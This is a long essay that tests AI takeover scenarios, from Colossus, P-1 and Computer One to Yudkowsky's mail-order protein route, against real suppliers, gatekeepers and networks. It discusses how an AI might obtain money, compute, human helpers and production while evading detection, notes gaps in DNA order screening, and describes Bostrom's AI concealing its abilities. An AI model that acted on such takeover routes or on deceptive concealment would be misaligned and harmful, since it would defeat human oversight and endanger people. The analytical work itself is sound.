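# The real-world systems that AI takeover stories depend on, from the 1960s to 2026

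## What a takeover story needs from the world, and how to check it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over people, or over the whole world, and the humans who built them cannot get it back. Playwrights and novelists have imagined it for a century. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise against their makers. More recently, researchers who consider takeover a real danger have written stories about it in academic papers, blog posts and books. A takeover story is any narrative, whether fiction or part of an argument about risk, that describes step by step how an AI gets from its starting position to power.

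Researchers tell takeover stories mainly to meet the objection that an AI is just software on a computer and has no hands. Holden Karnofsky lists "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?" among the objections he hears most often in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He writes that many people find the thought of AI going to war with humans "comical and wild", and he wants to make it feel serious. The post leaves aside why an AI would attack anybody and asks only whether the attack could succeed. In his short answer, he compares AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet. If those people tried to bring down civilisation using only the internet, he argues, people on Earth would be right to worry.

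Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, compare a digital AI to a crime boss who runs his empire from prison. The comparison appears in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is fair, but an imprisoned boss has lieutenants, bank accounts and a reputation that he acquired while free. An AI would have to get the equivalents from nothing, through a network connection, and a takeover story describes how it does so.

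### Good's intelligence explosion

Most of the researchers' stories start from an idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

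The idea of an intelligence explosion has lasted. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with it, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is named after it. The result of such an explosion is now usually called superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

Good's argument is about thinking, however, and does not cover how the machine would pay for a component or get a door opened. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches AI risk, covers such practical steps in one sentence. A superintelligence would break into vulnerable networks, use them for more computing power, take over machines it could reach through the internet, build further machines with those, and invent nanotechnology, all faster than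 people could respond. That may be right, but without a supplier, a price or a date, there is hardly anything to check. Writers who want to convince a sceptic have to supply such details, which readers can then look up.

### The five needs

The AI in a takeover story must obtain five things that other people own or control: money, computing power, human helpers, physical production, and cover, meaning a way to act without anyone identifying it. For each one, the writer relies on a presupposed system, which is a real service, network or market that the story often doesn't mention. The story's route is the sequence of these systems that the AI uses to get from its starting place to power. A gatekeeper is a company, official or check that could refuse the AI the use of one of them.

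Computing power comes early in many routes, because an AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. An AI that runs only in its maker's data centre can be stopped by whoever can switch that off. It could avoid this through cloud computing, which means renting computers over the internet by the hour or second, including the graphics chips (GPUs) on which AI models run. More computers would also let it run more copies of itself. Karnofsky, working from another researcher's cost estimates, estimates that the machines that trained the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He calls the example simplified, and it rests on a guess that such an AI arrives around 2036. Still, it explains why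 he cares so much about where the machines are and whose name they are in. In his version, human allies rent the servers and buy the property, so that on paper everything belongs to a person.

An AI might earn money online, trade for it, steal it, or persuade a rich person to hand it over, but keeping it would be harder. A bank account belongs to a legal person, and banks must check a customer's identity before opening one, a duty known as "know your customer". Cryptocurrency doesn't require a bank. It is digital money recorded on a shared public ledger, and anyone who holds the right secret key can spend it.

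In a takeover story, the AI can get human help through a gig platform, a website where strangers take on single tasks for pay, online or in person. It can also use friends, dupes or victims of blackmail. Any of these helpers is a gatekeeper too, since they can ask questions or go to the police.

Sceptics press hardest on physical production. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI points out that few if any robots have the dexterity to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers, so an AI that got rid of humanity too early would have nobody to maintain its data centre. One reader replied that this would soon change, which may be true, but anyone telling a takeover story has to say when. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might not need robots at all, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Their suggestion builds on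 an older one that relies on custom DNA synthesis, a commercial service that makes a DNA strand to a customer's written sequence and posts it. Yudkowsky (2008) used the general term "rapid infrastructure" for what the AI seeks here, meaning any way of acting on the physical world quickly and on a large scale.

Cover differs from the other needs because the AI must have it while it is getting everything else. Without cover, an investigator can follow the money to the computers, and the computers to the AI. Writers also leave this need unstated more often than any other. A character "opens an account" or "hires someone", and the reader does not stop to ask in what name.

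To use any of these systems, an AI must have a way to reach them. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks in many steps. The institute's FAQ responded to readers who proposed keeping a superintelligence off the internet. It argued that the owners would be tempted to connect it because it could then do more for them, and that another laboratory would build a second one anyway. AI companies have since made the connection part of their products. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes the powerful AI he expects as a system with no body that can order materials, direct people and control laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei runs Anthropic, which is trying to build such a system.

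### Carlsmith's list

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already drawn up a longer list of the things a power-seeking AI would want. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that circulated widely as a paper in 2022, starts from the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. An AI that plans well and has a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to collect them. Carlsmith lists money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence.

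Carlsmith's evidence that machines can learn this unprompted is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the arena. Carlsmith grants that the simulated world was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the players did. The experiment makes the general claim plausible, but it is little evidence about whether a machine would open a bank account.

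Later in the report he goes through eleven factors that could decide whether a bid for power comes off. Five of them match the five needs closely:

| Need | Carlsmith's factor | Ways he suggests of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Financial resources | Stealing, investing, selling goods and services, influence over rich people |
| Computing power | Compute | Hacking, buying, renting, manufacturing |
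| Human helpers | Human labour | Payment, promises, persuasion, coercion |
| Physical production | Automated infrastructure | Control of factories, laboratories, vehicles, general-purpose robots |
| Cover | Secrecy | Shell companies, impersonating humans, working where few people are watching |

The other six are capability enhancement, hacking, social influence, technology development, coordination between copies, and destructive capacity. These are mostly things the AI does, or becomes able to do, once it has a foothold. Hacking can meet nearly any of the needs without asking permission, but it still leaves a gatekeeper. Instead of a person who could refuse a sale, the AI faces a person who guards the system and might notice the intrusion.

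Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later. But he included the list partly to show the obstacles an AI would face, and he calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". A laboratory might notice that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut the AI down. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large-scale manufacturing is hard to hide. He also expects future defenders to be better equipped than those of 2021, perhaps with AI of their own.

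### Four questions and three grades

Whether an AI could have got what it wanted from a given supplier in a given year is a factual question about the supplier. The main reason to check stories this way is that people can agree on the answer even if they disagree completely about how clever machines will become.

Governments already use a related method, scenario analysis, in fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) apply it to AI. They name a threat, describe a plausible situation in which it comes about, and ask how the US federal government would detect it and respond, and where the gaps are. One of their three scenarios is an AI that escapes its developer's control. They judge scenarios by plausibility and warn that their own are "merely illustrative". They take each scenario as given and test the government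 against it, whereas the check on a takeover story tests the story against the world by asking four questions about each step.

1. Did the system exist when the author wrote?
2. Was it large enough, and fast enough, for what the AI does with it?
3. Who were its gatekeepers, and did they in practice refuse customers of this kind?
4. If you take the system away, does the story still work?

The date in the opening question refers to when the story was written, even if it is set decades later. An author may correctly anticipate a service that nobody sells yet, so the state of the system in 2026 needs a separate answer. For gatekeepers, what matters is what they do in practice, because a company may never enforce a rule in its terms, and a clerk with no rule to follow may still find an order odd and phone someone about it.

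The answers about existence, size and gatekeepers determine a step's grade. A step is *available* if the system existed at the scale the step requires and an AI could probably have got past the checks of the day. It is *stretched* if the system existed but the step requires more volume, more speed or a more careless gatekeeper than there was. It is *invented* if no such system existed. Taking the system away shows how much the grade matters, but does not change it. An AI that cannot get money in one way may get it in another, whereas some steps have no substitute.

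Suppose somebody published this one-sentence story in 2015. An AI at an insurance company writes crime novels under a pen name, rents computers with the royalties, copies itself onto them, pays a retired machinist to equip a workshop, and has an automatic factory build enough flying robots in a week to occupy every capital city.

In 2015 practically anyone could publish a novel through an online bookshop. A pen name would have hidden the AI from its readers, but it would still have had to get past the shop and the bank, because the shop would have asked for a legal name and somewhere to send the money. Few such novels earn much, either. This step is a stretch, but it is easy to replace, since the AI could have translated documents or written software for pay.

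The rented computers are harder to grade because the sentence gives no number. Several large companies would rent machines to a customer with a payment card, so the step is available for a modest number. For as many as a large data centre holds, it is stretched at best, because an order of that size would involve a salesman and a contract. A checker should note when a good grade depends on the story being vague. The provider could close the account, and the insurance company might notice a very large file leaving its network. Without rented machines, the AI would have to steal computing time, and a different party would control its access.

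The machinist has a skill and wants work, and if he refused, the AI could ask another. But he is there only to make the story feel solid. The events would be the same without a machinist, because the factory uses nothing that his workshop makes.

The factory is invented. Plants with very few workers existed in 2015, but none took an order from a stranger for a vast fleet of flying robots and filled it within a week. Nothing else in the story could replace it, and without it the AI has only some royalties, some servers and a machinist on the payroll, about what a small business has. The author could answer that a superintelligence would design such a factory and find people to build it. Perhaps it would, but that step would then rest entirely on Good's intelligence explosion and not on any fact about factories. The ordinary steps before it do not make it more likely, however well they check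 out. Writers on AI risk dispute what a failed step proves about the danger in general.

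## 1960s to 1990s: missile systems, mainframes and telephone lines

In takeover stories from the 1960s to the 1990s, either a government gives the AI power outright, or the AI spreads through computers that companies, universities and armed forces already own. The AI hardly ever buys anything, so checking these stories means looking up warning radars and leased telephone lines rather than shops and banks.

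### Colossus

*Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, is set in a future United States of North America that has spent ten years building Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains, to run its nuclear defence. Charles Forbin, the scientist in charge, has doubts about giving it that much power. The President has none, and he tells the world that a machine is now responsible for defending the nation. According to SFFWorld's review, *Colossus by D. F. Jones* (2015), the government reasons that the computer takes in more data than any person, cannot lose its temper, and should free money that now goes to the army. Colossus therefore begins the story with weapons, electricity, computing power and a staff, because the President, the only person whose approval it needed, was eager to give it.

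The builders deliberately give Colossus no off switch, because an enemy could also use any control that let Forbin's staff stop it. Once it is running, "no human being can touch" it, according to a line from the book quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1967). SFFWorld's reviewer found the builders' reason "plausible, but not great" and thought the characters too trusting.

Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks to talk to it. Both governments agree. The two machines start with mathematics and are soon exchanging theories faster than anyone can follow. Alarmed, the President and his Soviet counterpart cut the line. Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and both refuse to shoot the missiles down until they are reconnected. The leaders restore the line and the computers destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands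 of people.

From then on, Colossus uses threats to get what AIs in later stories pay for. It has Guardian's inventor killed, orders Forbin to build a larger computer on the Isle of Wight, and evicts the islanders to make room for it. It keeps Forbin as its spokesman under what Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, calls "virtual house arrest". Colossus announces its rule to the whole world, so it doesn't need to hide what it does. To work against it in secret, Forbin pretends to have a love affair with his colleague Cleo Markham so that she can visit him and carry messages out.

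Their plot depends on the one thing Colossus still needs people for, which is physical work. Crews have to service the missiles, and the plotters use routine maintenance to disable the warheads one by one. Colossus notices, sets off a tampered warhead in its silo, and destroys Los Angeles as punishment.

Existing technology could have linked the two computers. Washington and Moscow had had a direct line since 1963, and it ran on teletype, the same kind of remote typewriter that Forbin's staff use to talk to Colossus. Shooting down the missiles is a stretch, because no missile defence protected Texas in 1966. Jones invented the handover of the arsenal, and the takeover depends on it, because without those weapons Colossus could only exchange text.

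### How far the real systems were automated

Jones was exaggerating a real system, the US Air Force's Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). This network of computers processed radar data and coordinated the defence against Soviet bombers. IBM, which made the computers, describes a 1956 prototype that could automatically calculate how best to use missiles and aircraft against an attack. IBM counts 27 centres in the finished network, while the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* lists 23 sites. The system was only semi-automatic because officers at consoles still directed the interceptions. By 1963, when the whole network was running, the main danger came from missiles instead of bombers.

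Missiles left much less time to respond, since one from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes and one from a submarine could arrive sooner (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained the American warning system to the Senate after a run of false alarms. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed most of the data and sent the results to three other command posts.

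If anything looked odd, the duty officers conferred. If they could not rule out a threat, they brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last stage was a conference with the President, which nobody had ever called. In 1979 the duty officers conferred 1,544 times on routine matters and 78 times on possible threats.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A faulty chip had caused the alarm. It was in a device that constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and it had turned some of the zeros into twos. Officers rejected the alarm within minutes because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not look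 like any sensible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, a flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that Americans depended on the computers but "we are not controlled by them", because only trained people could order any action. They were reassuring the public, but others were more worried by the alarms. After simulated attack data got into a NORAD computer in November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter in a secret letter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The letter is in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified records.

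The officers' success in 1980 is weak evidence that people do this job better than machines, because a computer could also have compared the screens with the radars. It is better evidence of what governments were willing to do. The United States had the warning computers and very little time, the situation that persuades Jones's President, but it still left the decision to people.

The Soviet Union later went further with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985. It could pass launch orders to the missile forces if an attack had killed the leadership, but by most accounts a few duty officers in a bunker still had to decide whether to launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot inspect the systems involved to verify this, but no government has claimed to have handed that decision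 to a machine, as the President does in Jones's novel.

### The Adolescence of P-1

The AI in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) starts with no systems under its control and has to break into them. Ryan knew the machines he was writing about. His publisher described him as a trouble-shooter in the computer industry, according to Kirkus Reviews (1977). His hero, Gregory Burgess, is a student in Canada who falls in love with the university's IBM mainframe, a large computer that many people share. Burgess writes a program that takes over a mainframe, hides in a small part of its memory, and follows the communication lines to other computers to try to take those over too. The program records its failed attempts so that it can do better next time, and it installs a copy of itself, with everything it has learned, on each computer it takes over.

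The university catches Burgess and expels him. He rents time on commercial computers, makes the program better at hiding, and releases it. It takes over 114 systems on its first day. When its success alarms him, he tries to kill it and thinks he has. Three years later it contacts him. By then it can hold a conversation and runs on about 20,000 mainframes, nearly all that exist in the United States.

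The program P-1 gets computing power and stays hidden by taking only what nobody will miss. In a passage quoted in SF Potpourri's *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014), it takes 18 of the 48 megabytes of storage at one large installation without slowing the computer down. The gatekeepers are the operators who run each computer, and they never notice.

P-1 also needs people's help to get a safe home. It has found a secret Defense Department computer centre, which Kirkus places in West Virginia, but the security is too good for it to take over from outside. It also wants a new kind of memory that only one scientist knows how to make, so it arranges grant money for Burgess, who sets up a company and recruits the scientist. A Navy investigator eventually traces the break-ins to Burgess and threatens him with prison, and P-1 moves into the secret centre as its security monitor.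 For this last step P-1 depends, much as Colossus does, on a military letting it in.

P-1 murders the investigator by altering an air traffic controller's screen, and the military decides to destroy the program. Soldiers wreck the microwave antennas it is trying to escape through, then storm the building. P-1 had given up the protection of being in thousands of places when it gathered itself in one fortress. The last page hints that a copy survived at Burgess's old university.

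In 1977 there was no network on which P-1 could have done all this. The ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, joined little more than a hundred computers. Many more mainframes had outside lines, but the lines mostly went to the owner's own terminals and branch offices, so a bank's computer usually had no connection to a university's. The lines were also slow. SF Potpourri quotes a size of 115 megabytes for P-1's file of past attempts, and sending that file once at 9,600 bits per second, which was fast for a telephone line then, would have taken more than a day. All the computers that P-1 controls hold about 5,800 megabytes in total, less than the working memory of many phones today. A reviewer in the computer magazine *BYTE* complained in 1981 that an intelligent program could not run on such machines, and suggested that Ryan should have set the book in the 1990s.

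The spread is therefore exaggerated, in both the number of computers and the speed, but a program had already moved by itself between computers on the ARPANET. Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* argues that Ryan took his idea from this program, called Creeper, which did no harm and printed the message ["I'm the creeper catch me if you can"](S9) on a teletype.

Eleven years after the novel came out, a real program did something like what P-1 does. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, which copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It exploited flaws in common mail and directory software, guessed passwords, and used trusted connections between computers. The worm could infect only two makes of machine running one family of the Unix operating system. It is usually estimated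 to have reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, but that figure is a rough guess.

SF Potpourri's reviewer found it dated that every computer in Ryan's book comes from IBM. Morris's worm is evidence that Ryan was right to make them alike, because a single trick works on thousands of machines only if they share the same flaw. He was also right that such a program needs neither money nor anyone's consent. But P-1 hides far better than the worm did. The worm sometimes reinfected the same computers, and the extra copies slowed them to a crawl. Administrators noticed within hours, and programmers at several universities had fixes ready within a day or so. The worm could not learn and had no use for the computers it reached, so it is evidence only for the way P-1 spreads.

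### One civil network and an automated army

In Warwick Collins's novel *Computer One* (1993), people have already connected everything to Computer One, an international civil network, so the story has no break-in. The network runs all the world's "production, transportation and commerce" (Publishers Weekly, *Computer One*, 1997) and repairs itself. People have so little work left that their main problem is filling their leisure time. With radioactivity in the atmosphere already rising, biology professor Enzo Yakuda argues that a machine able to maintain and reproduce itself counts as a species and will remove humans, its main competitor.

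According to the Kirkus review of *Computer One* (1997), the network attacks Yakuda and a colleague by turning the mirrors of a solar power station on them, burning the colleague to death. People living underground, away from the network, take Yakuda in, and he and a team of specialists eventually disable the network with a "supervirus". The humans' weapon is thus a self-spreading program, which was the threat in Ryan's book.

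The story begins with all five needs already met and no gatekeepers left. In 1993 the internet carried mail and files between universities and companies, but it did not control the world's factories or climate. Self-repair is the story's larger invention, because it removes the sceptics' objection about maintenance.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, forecast a machine takeover in *March of the Machines* (1997). In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article published the day after the book, he wrote that intelligent networks with no physical reach could do no more than take over the banks, the stock exchange and trade. The danger would come when somebody gave them "a military presence", such as a system that answered an attack with missiles or pilotless fighters without human action. If both sides had one, each system would have a reason to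 fire first. Switching a system off would leave its owners defenceless, which is nearly the reason Jones's engineers left out the switch.

Parts of such an army existed in 1997. Cruise missiles steered themselves to their targets, and the Phalanx gun on American warships could fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. But an army that chose its own wars did not exist, so this step is also invented, though it is closer to real weapons than anything in Collins.

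Warwick's machines also need human labourers. In a mailing list post, Fehlinger (1999) quoted part of a chapter set in 2050, in which the machines keep people in camps and work them until they wear out, at about age 28. The machines use people because they can climb over rough ground and into awkward spaces. Such work is still hard for robots, so this detail is still plausible, even if the camps are there to horrify the reader.

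Andrew (1999) made the best objection to Warwick in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of the revised edition of Warwick's book. He argued that a breakaway group of machines would have to fight people who still had loyal machines on their side. That makes a takeover look less likely, though the objection applies less well to Colossus, because the only machine equal to it joins it.

### Why these machines rarely bought anything

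None of these four AIs makes an anonymous payment. Colossus gets what it wants through threats, Computer One already runs commerce, and Warwick's networks run the banks and so have no need to open an account.

Computers could be rented throughout the period, and Burgess rents one, but most customers were institutions with contracts. A program that could break into any mainframe had no reason to rent one. Finding strangers to hire was harder still because there were no gig platforms. Jones and Ryan both give the machine a helper it already knows, the man who made it.

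P-1 is one exception, since its grant money pays for a company and a scientist's work, although Burgess does the recruiting. Another is Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), in which a computer that joins a revolt on the Moon invents a human leader, Adam Selene, whose followers know him only by voice and on screen. The clearest example of hiring is in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), in which an AI called Wintermute wants to escape the limits its owners have set. Through a human front man, it recruits a ruined hacker named Case, whose pay includes surgery to repair his damaged nerves. Case takes the job without knowing he is working for an AI.

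## From 2006: DNA and proteins ordered by post

The AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known story needs only somebody willing to open a parcel and mix what is inside, because it buys everything else from companies that take orders by email. Wintermute, the AI in *Neuromancer*, has to recruit a man with rare skills. Yudkowsky's story appears in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). A draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky 2006) is dated 31 August 2006, so the story should be checked against what was possible in 2006.

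The AI's building material is protein. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, amino acids, and a stretch of DNA spells out their order, using three DNA letters for each. The finished chain folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely decides what the protein does. Working out the shape from the order is the protein folding problem, which biologists had been stuck on for decades. The route has five steps:

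1. The AI solves protein folding well enough to write DNA sequences whose proteins will do particular jobs together.
2. It emails the sequences to online laboratories, which make the material and send it by courier.
3. It finds one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing them.
4. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude machine in liquid, which takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker fixed to the beaker.
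5. That machine builds a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things with molecular precision.

Yudkowsky guesses that all this might take about a week, starting when the AI becomes able to solve protein folding.

### Why the AI avoids factories

Yudkowsky was answering the objection that however fast a machine thinks, it can act no faster than it can get human hands to work. He asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through extremely slow tentacles. The people inside would put all their ingenuity into finding something faster. By his arithmetic, a mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a year in 31 seconds. To such a mind, a factory that depends on deliveries and night shifts would also be extremely slow.

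The AI would instead seek rapid infrastructure on a large scale. Molecular nanotechnology would qualify partly because its smallest movements are so quick. He cites the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1992 calculations that molecular arms could make more than a million movements a second. Such machines could also build copies of themselves from atoms, which are everywhere. Copying matters more than speed here. If a machine weighing a billionth of a gram and all its copies each copied themselves every hour, they would together weigh more than a tonne after about 50 hours. The hour is only an illustration, but some bacteria copy themselves in twenty minutes.

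Unlike a factory, a parcel of proteins needs no land or staff and is hidden from the neighbours. In 2006, a DNA supplier was one of the few businesses that would make a molecule from a sequence in an emailed file.

Yudkowsky was thinking about nanotechnology before he thought of ordering DNA and proteins by post. A forum post, *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes an early forecast of his that a nanotechnology war would happen before 2015. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length plan for building a safe AI, takes as its default an AI that improves itself to superintelligence and then reaches nanotechnology by "the minimum-time material trajectory". This is the same idea as the five steps, the fastest physical route to the goal, but he names no supplier or helper where he sets out the default.

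Nanotechnology also served as a safety margin in that plan. Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume that the AI already had its own nanotechnology, just as a bridge engineer assumes heavier lorries than she expects. This assumption did not require an account of how the AI had obtained the technology. After writing the new chapter, Yudkowsky asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it, so the version with the courier became the standard introduction to his views.

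### What the shops sold in 2006

The opening step is invented, because nobody could do what it requires in 2006. McLaughlin wrote in *Solving protein folding in your lunch break* that modelling the folding of larger proteins was beyond even the fastest computers. He was reporting the launch of folding@home, a Stanford project that used idle time on volunteers' machines. Biologists hold a contest every two years to predict the shapes of proteins, and in 2006 even the best entries for the hardest proteins got less than half marks.

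The AI's task is also harder than the contest. A contestant is given a sequence and predicts its shape, whereas the AI starts from a job it wants done and has to find a sequence that does it. In 2003, David Baker's laboratory in Seattle designed a small protein with a shape unknown in nature, but the protein did nothing except hold that shape. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a superintelligence is supposed to be able to solve such problems, and that no supplier can stop it from working on them.

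The DNA suppliers were real. Yudkowsky writes that "many labs currently offer this service" and that some boast of a 72-hour turnaround. That was true of short strands, which researchers bought every day for routine tests, but a whole gene usually took weeks and cost between one and two dollars a letter. A protein of 300 amino acids needs 900 letters, so its gene would have cost roughly $900 to $1,800, and the genes for twenty such proteins $18,000 to $36,000. Yudkowsky does not say how the AI gets this money or whose name it uses to open an account.

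The parcel must also contain proteins, but the laboratories in his story offer "DNA synthesis, peptide sequencing, and FedEx delivery", and "sequencing" seems to be the wrong word. Peptide sequencing reads the order of the amino acids in an existing protein. A laboratory can use it to check its work, but not to make proteins. He may have meant peptide synthesis, the chemical building of amino acid chains, which companies did sell, though mostly for chains of a few dozen. To make a longer protein, a company usually puts the gene into living cells, grows them and extracts the protein.

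Companies also sold proteins made to order, but delivery was slow. In an undated Biocompare review, *Protein Expression and Protein Purification Services From GenScript*, a Yale student was pleased that repeat orders of a protein arrived within a month, but warned that complicated orders could take much longer. Repeat orders are easier because the company has already worked out how to make the protein.

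So an AI with money could have bought its proteins in 2006, but hardly in a week, and this step of the story is stretched. Even with three-day deliveries, a week leaves time for one order, one mixing and perhaps a second try. Researchers who design proteins expect most of them to fail, and each failure would mean waiting for another delivery. Yudkowsky points out that a week would give his AI 19,500 years of thinking time, but it could still run only one or two experiments.

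He needed only one stranger to receive the vials, and some people would certainly do odd things for someone they had met online.

### Who would have refused the order

That same spring, James Randerson, a science correspondent at the *Guardian* in London, tested whether a member of the public could buy DNA from a dangerous organism by post. He asked Drew Endy, a bioengineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to help him do it safely. In their emails, which MIT keeps in its archive (Randerson and Endy, 2006), Randerson explained that some companies had safeguards and others did not. He planned to order a harmless fragment and destroy it on arrival.

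Endy refused. He thought a public demonstration would raise the risk of misuse without helping anyone fix the problem, and he warned that even an altered fragment might set off a false alarm in a test for the real virus. He suggested that Randerson instead report on an upcoming meeting in Berkeley, where academics and companies planned to agree on a way to screen orders. He also blind-copied his refusal to people he knew at DNA companies so that they would not help by accident.

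In June the *Guardian* reported that a British company had posted a short fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. Endy's warning had not prevented the sale, and at least one supplier was evidently not checking carefully what it sold or where it sent it.

This makes Yudkowsky's second step seem more plausible about getting the order past gatekeepers than about speed. If a newspaper could get a piece of smallpox DNA sent to a private address, an AI could probably have got unknown proteins sent to one. A company that screened orders would have compared them with a list of known pathogens and toxins, which would not have included the machine parts the AI in this story wants. A clerk who asked what the proteins were for would have been more of an obstacle, but no law in 2006 required clerks to ask.

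### The beaker

No firm sold the last two steps, and nobody had done them in a laboratory. The ribosome, which Yudkowsky mentions, is a natural model for the crude machine. It is the part of a cell that reads a genetic message and builds the matching protein, and it is good evidence that a machine of this general kind can exist. But no researcher had built an artificial one from scratch, let alone one that could take instructions from a loudspeaker. The closest work that year was by Paul Rothemund at the California Institute of Technology, who got strands of DNA to fold themselves into tiny flat shapes, including smiley faces, but these did not move or build anything.

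The story's next step, from there to molecular nanotechnology, is invented, like the one before it. It drew on Drexler's calculations, but in 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the government's nanotechnology programme and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such manufacturing systems might one day work.

Without the DNA companies, the AI would need its own laboratory or a friend with access to one, which is slower and more conspicuous but not absurd. Yudkowsky expects it to find another path like this whenever one is blocked. Without the crude machine, though, the AI would have only a stranger holding a beaker of expensive protein. He allows that the rapid infrastructure might be something other than nanotechnology, but he gives no example.

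### Bostrom's copy and Yudkowsky's rewrite

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the route to a much larger readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). He repeated the five steps almost word for word, including peptide sequencing, as an example of how an AI might get from a computer to the physical world. Eight years on, he still described the laboratories as promising delivery in 72 hours.

He added that a superintelligence is needed only to solve protein folding and to get from the crude machine to an advanced one. The other steps, he argues, need no more than human ability, since people on the internet talk strangers into following simple instructions every day, and a human thought up the whole plan. His division almost matches the grades, with real suppliers for the steps he thinks humans could do and none for the steps he thinks need a superintelligence.

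Bostrom also made the route part of a longer takeover. His AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities from the people running it, and acts openly only when it is too strong to resist. He suggests that it might spread its nanotechnology thinly over the whole globe before anybody knows that it exists. If it has no internet connection, it has to talk or hack its way out of the laboratory before it can order anything. This account explains some of the concealment that Yudkowsky left out, but Bostrom doesn't say who receives the delivery either.

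In June 2022, Yudkowsky retold the story, with several details changed, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a widely read post on the forum LessWrong.

| | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Yudkowsky, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | The opening step | No longer a step |
| Supplier | Laboratories offering DNA synthesis and "peptide sequencing" | Firms that take a DNA sequence by email and send back proteins |
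| Helper | Paid, blackmailed or fooled | Bribed or persuaded, with no idea that an AI is involved |
| What forms in the beaker | A primitive system that takes outside instructions | A first-stage nanofactory |
| What comes out at the end | Molecular nanotechnology in general | "Diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and air |
| Time | About a week | None given |

The new wording corrects the mistake about peptides, and by 2022 plenty of companies made proteins to order. But it also leaves out the week given in the earlier version, so the story's timing can no longer be checked against suppliers' delivery times. The ending is more definite too. In 2006 the AI could rearrange the solar system as it liked, while in 2022 the bacteria enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment.

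### AlphaFold as a test

Yudkowsky dropped protein folding because an AI had by then largely solved the part people argued about most. He writes in the 2022 post that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and that this objection is now less common.

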